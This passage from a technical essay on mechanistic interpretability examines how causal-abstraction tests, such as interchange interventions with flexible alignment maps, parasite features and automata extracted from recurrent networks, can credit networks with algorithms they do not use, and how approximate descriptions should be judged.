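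It is harder to decide how complicated the map may be. Rotations are fairly simple. Allowing any map at all brings back the problem of the rock in a new form, because *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network then implements any algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues invent a circuit that shows why this is difficult. One hidden variable checks whether the first pair matches. The other computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and the output copies it. Nothing in the circuit compares the second pair by itself, but the result of that comparison can be recovered because it is 1 exactly when the two hidden variables agree. To set B₁ in this circuit, we would have to fix the first hidden variable and also rewire the second to depend only on the third and fourth inputs.

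Geiger and colleagues are inclined to say that this circuit does implement the algorithm with three checks, because we can still control it as the algorithm describes. They accept that many people will feel otherwise, and think this is because such an implementation explains little. The sceptics seem to be right. If we must rewire a circuit before it has a separate step for the second pair, the step belongs to the rewired circuit. The rotated variables in the trained network are different, because we can set them by changing activations without altering any mechanism.

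Geiger and colleagues use three criteria for whether hidden units *represent* something: the units must carry information about it, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the units to be wrong. The units h₃ and h₄ in the hand-built network meet all three. They are equal exactly when the two inputs in the second pair are equal, and later layers depend on them. If we set them to 1 and 0 while the network processes (1, 0, 1, 1), they are wrong about the second pair, and the network answers "yes" instead of "no", as it would if the inputs in that pair differed.

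### If computation is not a causal notion

This approach assumes that computational explanation is a kind of causal explanation. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that some philosophers, including Gualtiero Piccinini, reject this assumption. On Piccinini's account, a system computes only if it is a mechanism that has the function of processing certain inputs according to a rule. A storm has a rich causal structure that meteorologists can model on a computer, but it has no such function. Matching a causal model would therefore not be enough to show that a system computes, because every physical system matches some causal model.

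The objection works well for storms and rocks but is weaker for trained networks. Their builders gave them a task, so a wrong answer counts as a malfunction in a way that a change in the weather doesn't. It is harder to assign functions to the hidden units, because training rewarded the network for correct answers, and nobody rewarded h₁ and h₂, or their rotated counterparts, for checking equality. Someone who follows Piccinini could reply that checking equality is their function because it is how they contribute to the correct answers, much as a heart's function is to pump. But we would still need interventions to find out what they contribute, so the causal test would be necessary, even if it is not sufficient.

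Other philosophers doubt that there is any fact about what a system computes. *Computation and Representation in Cognitive Neuroscience* (2018) describes antirealists who regard talk of computation as a helpful gloss at best and a misleading metaphor at worst. Richmond (2022), in *How Computation Explains*, takes the milder view that computational models help scientists capture the causal structures they are looking for, and that we can understand how without a metaphysics of computation. Either view could be right without changing the results of the 512 swaps, each of which tests whether the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

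## How a wrong algorithm can pass the tests

A network can score 100% on interchange interventions for an algorithm that it doesn't use. This can happen because the alignment map computes the answers itself, because several algorithms fit equally well, or because swapping activations connects two things that are normally separate in the network. In one well-studied family of small networks, researchers found different algorithms, and each group had experiments to support its own.

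### When the map supplies the answers

Sutter and colleagues proved that if the alignment map may be any invertible function, then a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm for the same task, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
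- The network has enough layers and units to give every variable a place in the right order, with a unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The task with two pairs shows how the proof works. Suppose a layer meets these conditions, and we want to find in that layer an algorithm with one hidden variable. If we number the 16 inputs, the map can turn the layer's activations for input 6 into the code (6, 6), those for input 9 into (9, 9), and so on. We then let the first number stand for the variable. The definition allows this because the number identifies the input, which determines the variable's value.

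Swapping the first number from input 9 into input 6 gives (9, 6). No input has this code, so we can choose which activations it turns back into. We work out what the algorithm would output after the swap and pick activations that make the network give that output. We do this for each of the 240 mixed codes, so every swap gives the predicted result. The same argument works with infinitely many inputs, since a layer has more possible activations than there are mixed codes.

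The hand-built network for this task breaks the second assumption, which is why we could rule out the algorithm that compares x₁ with x₃. But most networks probably don't lose information so neatly. Sutter and colleagues also proved that transformers, the design behind most language models, almost surely keep all inputs distinct before training, if we ignore rounding.

The proof shows only that a map exists, so the researchers tested whether they could find one. They used a second, reversible neural network as the map and trained it to pass the swaps. On the task with two pairs, the score with rotations had fallen substantially in the third layer, which suggested that later layers no longer held the two equality checks in a usable form. With the more flexible maps, the score stayed close to 100% in every layer, so where the variables appeared to be depended on which maps the researchers allowed.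 The flexible maps still scored over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

Sutter and colleagues got a more striking result with Pythia, a family of fairly small language models. The models had to continue sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm picks the name using one variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order the second time. With flexible maps, the score was 100% for models of every size before any training. These untrained models couldn't do the task at all, so the theorem doesn't cover them, because it assumes that the network gives the right answers.

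The maps seem to have been hard to learn for only one of the algorithms tested, although Geiger and colleagues write that the maps were strikingly hard to find and that even reversible networks with many layers couldn't learn them. That algorithm copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step, and its score stayed near 50% with every kind of map.

A map can create a variable without being a huge table. Geiger and colleagues invented a circuit that has no separate step for the second pair. Its hidden variables are D₁ (whether the first pair matches) and D₂ (the final answer). We can redefine these variables by keeping D₁ as B₁ and letting B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ agree.

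We can then repeat the swap from the hand-built network, with (1, 0, 0, 1) as the base and (0, 0, 1, 1) as the source.

| | D₁ | D₂ | B₁ | B₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Base with the source's B₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |

The algorithm with three equality checks predicts "no", so the circuit passes. The same calculation works for all 512 swaps. Fixing B₁ for every input at once would require rewiring the circuit, but a swap has to work for only one input at a time. The map calculates a new D₂ for that input, although we meant to change only the first comparison, and the score of 100% doesn't show this.

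No linear map could do the same. Start with D₁ and D₂ both at 0, where the first pair differs, the second matches and the answer is "no". Swapping in B₂ from a source where only D₁ or only D₂ is 1 should change the answer to "yes", because the second pair differs in that source. Each of these two swaps therefore has to push the output over the threshold for "yes". With a linear map, swapping in B₂ from a source where both are 1 moves the output by the sum of those two pushes, which also takes it over the threshold. But the second pair matches in that source, so the answer should stay "no".

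### Several algorithms for one network

Even with a simple map, more than one algorithm may pass. For example, a network might take three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, each 0 or 1. It copies each one into its own hidden unit and outputs "yes" if the three units add up to more than 2.5. One algorithm first checks whether x₁ and x₂ are both 1, then checks x₃. Another first checks x₂ and x₃, then x₁.

To test the first algorithm, we replace the values of the first two hidden units in the base run with their values from the source run. With (0, 1, 1) as the base and (1, 1, 0) as the source, the hidden units become 1, 1 and 1, and the network answers "yes". The algorithm gives the same answer, because x₁ and x₂ are both 1 in the source and x₃ is 1 in the base. The two answers match for all 64 combinations of base and source. The other algorithm also matches the network on all 64 if we replace the last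 two units instead. But the network adds the three units at once and does neither algorithm's check.

Méloux and colleagues found the same problem throughout the small networks they studied in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained these networks on functions of "true" and "false", which are simple enough for a program to list and test every candidate explanation. In some experiments they started from an algorithm and searched for a place in the network where it fitted. In others they started from a part of the network that reproduced the whole network's behaviour and looked for an interpretation of that part. Neither approach gave a unique answer. Several algorithms could fit one network, one algorithm could fit it in several places, several parts could reproduce the behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations.

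These networks were tiny, and nobody can list every candidate algorithm for a large language model. A larger network also has more places where an algorithm might fit. A researcher who finds one good match in a large model usually doesn't know how many others there are.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one we have lets us predict and control the network. This is reasonable for the network with three inputs if we only want to know its answers. Such an explanation doesn't help if we want to know which check comes first, because the network performs neither check.

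### A swap that joins two separate things

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a different failure, which needs only linear maps. Its thought experiment starts with a language model that handles English grammar well. A direction in one layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. We add one unit to this layer. The unit is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and 1 if it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one on every input.

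We then test an absurd rule, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The added unit can't affect the verb. Suppose, for example, that singular subjects have the value −0.5 along the number direction, and that the verb becomes plural above 0. The alignment map replaces the gender unit g and the number value n with their sum and difference, and we use the sum to represent the rule's variable.

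| | g | n | g + n | n − g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | singular |
| "The woman" | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | singular |
| "The man" with the woman's g + n | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | plural |

After the swap, the verb is plural, so it looks as if gender controls the verb, although the model has no connection between them. Because the genders differed, the sum changed, and converting the sum and difference back into g and n moved part of that change into n.

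Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. It needs one direction that separates the inputs into two groups and another that steers the output, where the network doesn't use the first to drive the second. They prove that if both directions exist, and the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each, some invertible linear map makes the two directions look like a single variable. They also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions.

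They then looked for parasite features in real models, without adding any units. Their maps first rotated the activations and then applied an invertible linear map to just two of the new coordinates, which made the maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, they used these maps to find a variable through which the subject's gender strongly affected the number of the verb. Rotations alone had some effect, but it was less consistent.

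Nobody would believe the gender rule, because it fails when nothing is swapped: the model ordinarily follows "The woman" with a singular verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues accept that a parasite feature like this is harmless. Their arithmetic example is more worrying because its rule gives the right answers.

The model was Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Earlier researchers had proposed that it might add the ones digits, add the tens digits and keep a variable for whether to carry. With 27 + 64 as the base and 18 + 11 as the source, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Those researchers couldn't find such a variable using rotations, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues found one using the slightly more flexible maps.

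The results up to this point seemed to show that Llama carries. The researchers then moved prompts to points all over the plane that the map had found, and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal of the plane, but the answer changed by 10 along the other diagonal. They ran the same test on subject-verb agreement, where the model does have to use the subject's number. There, the direction that separated singular from plural subjects could be lined up with the direction that changed the verb, and singular subjects already lay in the region that produces singular verbs.

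They also removed the plane from the model's activations. Accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. Losing the carry would normally do far more damage, since the adding machine got 45% of its answers wrong when it stopped carrying. Language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues point out, so the small drop doesn't prove the model never uses the plane. But they also found that the same method could make a carry change the answer by amounts other than 10, which is hard to explain if the map had found the model's own carry.

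The main weakness of their account is that it doesn't formally define what makes the two directions "causally independent". They offer two signs of independence. The directions may concern unrelated things, like gender and verb number, or they may not interact in the network's computation. The first sign can't be used for addition, because whether the ones digits carry should determine whether to add 10. The argument for addition depends on the shape of the plane and the effect of removing it. Even if that argument is right, Llama may have a carry variable somewhere else, perhaps in a form that linear maps can't find.

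This work continues a dispute from 2023 and 2024. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov and colleagues described illusions that also combine two directions. One separates the inputs but has no effect on the output. The other is dormant, so it doesn't vary between ordinary inputs but would change the output if activated. According to Sutter, Yao and colleagues, Makelov's group considered the combination unfaithful because it relies on a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable may also lie partly along such a direction.

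The small network for "x₁ and x₂" shows that the reply is right. The network's output depends only on h₁ + h₂, but the direction that stores x₁ also involves h₁ − h₂, which the output ignores. When we changed x₁ from 0 to 1, h₁ rose by 0.94 and h₂ by 0.34, so the sum rose by 1.28 and the difference by 0.60. We would not call x₁ an illusion in that network, because the layer only rotates the two inputs.

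This objection doesn't apply to parasite features, because they don't depend on directions that later layers ignore. The direction that separates the inputs may be useful elsewhere, and the direction that steers the output may be active on ordinary inputs. The complaint is only that the network doesn't connect the two directions. This seems to be the right complaint, although it is harder to check than whether later layers ignore a direction.

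### Two readings of group multiplication

In all these cases, somebody knew or suspected that the algorithm was wrong. The research on group multiplication is closer to ordinary scientific disagreement. A *group* is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing them one after the other.

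Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that small networks learn to combine rearrangements of five objects by multiplying matrices. Each rearrangement corresponds to a matrix, and the product of two of these matrices corresponds to the combined rearrangement. To choose an answer, the network multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes each candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. With the simplest matrices, this sum counts the objects that end up where they started, which is 5 for the right candidate and at most 3 for any other.

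*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2024) studied similar networks and found a different algorithm, which sorts rearrangements into classes called *cosets*. For example, one class contains every rearrangement that moves the object in place 2 to place 4. If the first rearrangement belongs to this class, and the second moves whatever is in place 4 to place 1, together they move the object in place 2 to place 1. A few facts like this are enough to identify the answer without multiplying matrices.

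Both teams looked inside their networks and reported evidence for their own account. This is not very surprising, because the two accounts overlap. The simplest matrix for a rearrangement records where each object goes, so it contains the information about these classes. A network that used one method would therefore show many signs of the other.

In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) reassessed both accounts by a much stricter standard. Five objects give 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, and running a network on every pair proves how accurate it is. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to prove something about its accuracy with less computation. Wu and colleagues turned each explanation into a program that reads the weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy.

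The two earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. A later explanation, which combined parts of both and added structure they had missed, guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks, in about a third of the time needed to try every pair. Carefully chosen examples can't inflate a guarantee like this. But more than half of the networks didn't get one that high, and failing to get a guarantee doesn't show that an explanation is false, because it may only be incomplete or too loose to use in a proof. Nobody has a practical way to produce such guarantees for a large language model.

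### Making the tests harder to pass

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps. This excludes the re-carved circuit, and it gave more sensible results on the task with names. Linear maps came close to 100% on that task only when the model was fully trained, and their scores roughly followed the model's performance during training. But parasite features still pass the tests with linear maps. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy, so even these maps may partly learn the task themselves.

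A search restricted to linear maps may also miss an algorithm that is there. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that repeat sequences of symbols, using a vector's direction to record the symbol and its size to record the symbol's position. The restricted search would not find those variables. When they wrote, however, they knew of no non-linear variable of this kind in a pretrained large language model. The restriction is therefore a reasonable first choice for language models, but it is an assumption about how they store information, and the swaps don't test it.

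We could instead allow any map but penalise complicated ones. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, a map with eight layers scored close to 100% throughout training, whereas maps with one or two layers reached that score only later, so a map's complexity is informative. But nobody knows how large a gain in accuracy should justify an extra layer. Researchers had the same argument about *probes*, small programs trained to read a variable from a network's activations, and never settled it. A penalty also wouldn't exclude the gender rule, because its map only adds and subtracts two numbers.

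Comparing a trained network with an untrained one is an easy way to see how much the map can do alone. If both score 100%, as with the names, the test gives no evidence about whether the trained network has the algorithm. The comparison can even be misleading, since the smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it. It would probably also miss parasite features, because an untrained network is unlikely to have a direction that controls the number of a verb. The gender rule would then look like something the model had learned.

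Testing the map on new inputs is a good way to detect memorisation. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on some names and tested it on others, it scored low. But the result depends on what counts as new. The same kind of map had passed on new sentences that used familiar names. The parasite features also passed on prompts that Sutter, Yao and colleagues had held out of training. In the thought experiment, a new noun makes no difference, because the added unit records that noun's gender too, and the sum of g and n works as before.

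Geiger and colleagues respond to the theorem differently, accepting that, with no limit on the maps, every network that meets the assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. As with their circuit, they count control in the algorithm's terms as enough for implementation. But they hold that some such claims of implementation explain nothing. A good explanation should also let us predict what the network will do with untried inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with this.

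There is some evidence that better maps do help. Huang and colleagues (2025) used variables found with linear maps to predict how a model would perform on altered versions of a task. In one example, the task is to determine whether a price, which might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, lies between two numbers. Roughly, the model succeeded when it applied the algorithm it already had to the new input.

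This remedy from Geiger and colleagues is the most promising, but it partly changes the question from whether the network carries out the algorithm to when it is useful to say so. The control they mention is also less impressive when the map contains the answers, because whoever built the map first had to work them out from the algorithm.

Predicting a network's answers is also weak evidence of how it computes them when the network is nearly always right. Llama gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, so the carrying algorithm will predict its answers to new sums almost perfectly, whether or not the model carries. To learn more, we would have to look at the sums it gets wrong, or remove the supposed carry and see whether the answers to sums that need it fall by 10.

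## Descriptions that hold approximately or only for some inputs

Almost no description of a trained network is correct for every input. Even the hand-built network with four inputs deviates from its rule when one gap is far larger than the other, and Smolensky expected networks to match rules exactly only under ideal conditions. Anyone who describes a network by rules therefore has to decide how much error to accept.

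### Counting exceptions in bits

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) proposed a test for whether a pattern is real despite its exceptions. He used a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, where each row alternates ten black dots with ten white. A computer printed several copies and spoiled some of the dots at random. Sending a copy dot by dot takes 900 bits, one per dot, but it is often shorter to send the pattern and a list of the dots that break it. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it, exceptions included, is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

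Suppose a network has answered yes or no to 1,000 inputs, and we want to send its answers to someone who already has the inputs. Listing the answers takes 1,000 bits. If a rule predicts 970 of them, we can send the rule and then say which 30 it gets wrong. There are about 2¹⁹⁰ ways to choose 30 items out of 1,000, so identifying the right set takes about 190 bits. The rule therefore shortens the message only if we can state it in fewer than about 810 bits, or about 100 characters of ordinary text at 8 bits each.

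A rule that predicts only 700 of the answers has 300 exceptions, which take about 880 bits to list. This leaves about 120 bits, or 15 characters, for the rule itself. The line "if x1 == x2" would fit, but a rule of two or three sentences would make the message longer than the plain list. A rule that is wrong 30% of the time can therefore describe a real pattern, but only if it is very short.

A rule can also match a high percentage of a network's answers simply because the network usually gives the same answer. If the network answered "no" to 970 of 1,000 inputs, the rule "always no" would match it 97% of the time and take almost no bits to state. A longer rule with the same score would be a worse description.

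Two real patterns may fit the same data. Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to work harder. Both get rich, and Dennett saw no need to call either wrong. He thought the choice between such patterns might depend on how quickly we need an answer, how much calculation we can do and "how dangerous errors are".

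The bit count doesn't measure how much harm could come from relying on a rule where it fails. Suppose the 1,000 inputs are prescriptions, the network classifies each dose as safe or unsafe, and the rule "it rejects doses above the printed limit" has 30 exceptions. The rule is a reasonable summary if the exceptions are borderline doses for healthy adults, but relying on it could kill someone if they are overdoses for infants that the network classified as safe. The rule may even do better by Dennett's measure when the exceptions are infants, because "except infants" takes fewer bits than a list of 30 unrelated prescriptions.

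### Fidelity and faithfulness

A short description of a network's answers doesn't have to describe how the network produces them. The rule for addition compresses a table of 10,000 sums into a sentence, although the table stores the sums rather than computing them. Dennett accepted this, and thought that many small causes could together produce an orderly pattern without any single orderly process behind it.

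The *fidelity* of a description is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. This differs from being *faithful*, which means showing how the network produces its output. Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares the network's answers with the correct ones, so a description that matches every output of an inaccurate network, including its mistakes, has perfect fidelity.

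The literature often uses "faithful" for both ideas. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms et al., 2026) separates them into behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness requires the steps of the explanation to match the network's activations layer by layer, over a stated range of data. Like Dennett, the paper adds the length of an explanation to the amount of correction it needs. But the user also chooses how to measure error and sets a limit on it, then looks for the simplest explanation within that limit rather than the smallest total. A hospital could choose a measure that counts errors about infants more heavily. Two people who choose different measures or limits can therefore reasonably accept different descriptions of the same network.

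Researchers sometimes trace the steps in a large language model by training a second network to imitate part of it using more readable components. The second network can have high fidelity, meaning that its outputs closely match the original's, without being faithful to how the original works, and the two are easy to confuse. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that matching outputs can't show whether the readable components correspond to anything in the original model, and that only interventions on the original can.

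### When only some swaps succeed

Interventions often give partial results too. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, asked what to conclude if 70% of the swaps between two runs give the answer an algorithm predicts. The algorithm might be mostly right or completely misleading.

They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly, and tested several algorithms at each of its 12 layers. Up to layer 4 they could find each of the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 they could find only the total. Between those layers, the best fit among the algorithms that add two numbers first was the one that starts with the first two, but it still failed on some swaps. Another algorithm passed every swap in every layer because it specifies so little. Its only variable is the total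 of all three numbers, which leaves out the order of the additions.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of inputs for which a description specifies the intermediate steps, and they allowed different algorithms for different inputs. In a task with 64 logical expressions, a single algorithm covered at most half of the inputs if every swap had to succeed, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. If only 80% of the swaps had to succeed, one algorithm could cover all 64.

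A weakness of the combined descriptions is that a program chose the inputs for each algorithm by looking at which swaps had succeeded, so those inputs need not have anything in common. If no short rule picks them out, part of the description is just a list, and every item on it would count against the description under Dennett's measure. A list also gives no prediction for inputs that aren't on it. That hardly matters with 64 expressions, which researchers can test exhaustively, but it would matter a great deal for ordinary text.

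### Finite-state machines from recurrent networks

Researchers have looked for approximate symbolic descriptions of *recurrent networks* since around 1990. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time, computing a new state vector from the old one and the current symbol. A finite-state machine, like the automata in Putnam's argument about the rock, has a fixed list of states instead of a state vector. For example, a machine with the states "even" and "odd" can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s by changing state at every 1 and keeping the same state at every 0.

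Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on simple languages of 0s and 1s and described a way to extract a finite-state machine from a trained network. Most methods of the time collected the network's state vectors on many strings, grouped nearby vectors into clusters and treated each cluster as one state. They then recorded, for each cluster, which cluster each symbol led to.

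There was some reason to expect this to work, since *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings could often classify every test string correctly, including strings of up to 1,000 symbols. Das and Mozer built the clustering into the training, assuming that the network's true state was always one of a finite list but was obscured by noise.

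Kolen's *Fool's Gold* argued that methods that extract finite-state machines from recurrent networks by grouping nearby state vectors could find machines that weren't there. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they produce the same outputs for every possible future input, and two vectors can be close together but produce different outputs later. One of Kolen's examples repeatedly doubles a number and drops the whole-number part. If an observer records only whether each result is below a half, starting from 0.300 and from 0.301 gives the same record for six steps, but at the seventh the results are 0.400 and 0.528.

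| Doublings | From 0.300 | From 0.301 | Same side of a half? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | yes |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.602 | yes |
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.816 | yes |
| 6 | 0.200 | 0.264 | yes |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | no |

An observer who put both starting numbers in one cluster would find that this "state" sometimes leads to one output and sometimes to the other. Smaller clusters only delay the problem, because numbers a thousand times closer would still separate about ten doublings later. Kolen found the same behaviour in a network with three state units, where a thousand starting points within a distance of 0.01 began to give different outputs at the seventh step.

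Kolen's other example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes "r" or "l", depending on which side of a line the dot is on. Each turn of the wheel gives a run such as rrrlll, whose numbers of r's and l's differ by at most one. The runs from wheels of every speed form a language that no finite-state machine can recognise, because the machine would have to remember arbitrarily large numbers of r's. If the observer divides the circle into three regions, the runs look like rrrccclll, and recognising them takes a still more powerful kind of machine. The wheels are the same in both cases, so Kolen concluded that the kind of machine we find depends on how we divide up the states.

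The wheel is a weaker objection to extracting a finite-state machine from a trained network than the doubling example is. The builders of a network that accepts or rejects strings have already decided what its outputs are, so whether some finite-state machine gives the same outputs does not depend on how anyone divides the hidden states. The doubling example shows that a division chosen in advance can merge states that the network later treats differently. Some networks also have no exact finite-state description. *Representation Beyond Finite States*, by Wiles, Blair and Bodén, describes recurrent networks that learned to predict languages no finite-state machine can recognize.

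### Errors behind a perfect score

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided choosing the division in advance. They used L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which they could answer by having the network classify it. The second is whether a proposed machine is correct and, if not, what string it gets wrong. The network's classifications don't answer this directly, so they searched for such a string.

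1. They treat all of the network's state vectors as a single region.
2. They build a rough machine from the current regions and compare it with the machine that L* proposes.
3. If the two machines disagree about a string, they run the network on it.
4. If the network contradicts the proposed machine, they pass the string to L*, which revises its proposal. If it contradicts the rough machine, they split a region. Then they compare again.

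This partly answers Kolen's objection, because a region splits only when actual strings show that the network treats two states in it differently. But the two machines may agree with each other and still differ from the network on some strings.

For networks trained to imitate randomly generated ten-state machines, the method usually found a machine of about ten states within 30 seconds, with a fidelity of over 99% even on strings of 1,000 symbols. When Weiss and colleagues instead cut each unit's range in half, as an earlier method did, the extraction did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial machines often had more than 60,000 states.

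They also trained networks to recognise strings with balanced brackets, such as "(a(b))". One of these networks correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings. With each new counterexample, L* built a machine that handled one more level of nesting, until the machine handled eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. The search for counterexamples then found an unbalanced string that the network accepted. When they searched by random sampling instead, the resulting machine handled only two levels, and they found no such error.

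One network was trained to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. The description "it accepts email addresses" therefore matched its behaviour on all 42,000. But the search quickly found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which have no @ sign. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

A network that makes no errors on 2,000 randomly chosen strings probably has an error rate below about 0.15% on strings from the same source. The test strings came from the same source as the training strings, so the test score was accurate for that source but did not measure errors on strings from elsewhere. The best machine Weiss and colleagues extracted had 134 states and was little better than chance on the training strings, so it was not a good replacement for the obvious description. Even so, the attempt to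 extract a machine showed where the obvious description failed.

L* learns from the network's answers, so the machine it produces has high fidelity at best, and showing that it is faithful requires more evidence. The same is true of much recent work on language models. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that extracts finite-state machines from transformers treated as black boxes. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small machines from records of language-model agents' steps and uses them to predict the next step or a coming failure. These predictions can help someone monitor an agent even if the machine doesn't match the model's internal computation.

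### Stand-ins that diverge on new data

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified version of a network stays close to the original on new kinds of input. They trained small transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network had to find the most recent bracket that was still open. It did this by comparing a vector for the current position, the *query*, with vectors for earlier positions, the *keys*. The better a key matched the query, the more the network used information from that position.

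The researchers made three kinds of simplified network. One kept only the directions in which the keys and queries varied most. Another replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster, much as the early extraction methods did. The third left the vectors unchanged but used only the best-matching position.

With keys and queries reduced to four dimensions, the first simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model's predictions diverged considerably from the original's. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have concluded that the network generalised much worse than it did. The simplified vectors seem to have kept coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lost finer details that mattered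 for new arrangements.

The third stand-in failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. The stand-in's rule used only the best match, so it left out the interference from other positions that sometimes affected the original network.

Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained on Java to predict the next character of code. They simplified one *attention head* (a component that compares keys with queries) at a time. The worst case was words that had already appeared in the same function, where the simplified network agreed with the original on 75% of predictions in Java but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. More deeply nested Java code, another kind of new input, produced no clear gap.

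These were small networks, and the researchers had fitted the simplified vectors only to familiar data. More varied data might have closed some of the gaps. In *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried something like this on pretrained language models, partly using *sparse autoencoders*, which rewrite a layer's vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They argue that a model uses somewhat different directions on unfamiliar text, so a dictionary learned from familiar text fits less well there.

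Their remedy is to adjust the dictionary using vectors from the new text. Replacing the real vectors with the dictionary's version of them does some damage, and for GPT-2, on prompts designed to provoke false statements, the adjustment cut that damage by about 96%. For the much larger Llama 3.1, the reduction was only about 8%. The results for language models compare adjusted dictionaries with unadjusted ones on new text, so they don't show how much worse the original dictionaries did there than on familiar text. In one test with GPT-2, perfectly aligning the dictionary's main directions with those of the new text, without any further adjustment, made the dictionary worse at identifying which directions affected the output, so mismatched directions are not the whole problem.

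Filler-role formulas can carry over to unseen combinations, as *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* also reports. But Friedman and colleagues set a harder test by using inputs of a kind absent from the network's own training data.

### What to declare

How much error is acceptable in a description depends on its intended use, so the error rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the description is accurate enough. Any description should at least do better than a trivial rule such as always answering "no".

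Anyone using such a description first needs to know which inputs it covers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every explanation of a network's mechanism as relative to a particular behaviour and range of examples. The description "It accepts email addresses" should therefore have come with a statement of where the test strings came from. If a description covers only some inputs, it should also include a way to recognise them in advance, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it applies to a new input.

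Researchers should measure the error rate on inputs that were not used in the fitting, and state what they counted as an error. Predicting 97% of a network's answers is a different test from predicting the results of 97% of swaps.

A careful description also includes the kinds of input on which it fails. Useful warnings would be that the email network accepts some strings with no @ sign, and that the four-dimensional stand-in's agreement drops when brackets are arranged in new ways. Random samples can be used to estimate how common errors are, but they can easily miss a rare kind of error, as with the email network. To find rare errors, researchers have to search for inputs on which the network and the description disagree.

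## What a search for symbols can miss

A network may answer as a rule predicts on every input that anyone tries, and still contain activity that the search for rules could not have reported. We can put this worry as an argument:

1. A method reports only structures of the kind it looks for.
2. Researchers score a structure on the task they chose it to explain.
3. So important activity of another kind may stay unseen behind a good score.

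DISCOVER can fit only the roles that someone proposes, and distributed alignment search can find only the variables of an algorithm that someone has already written down.

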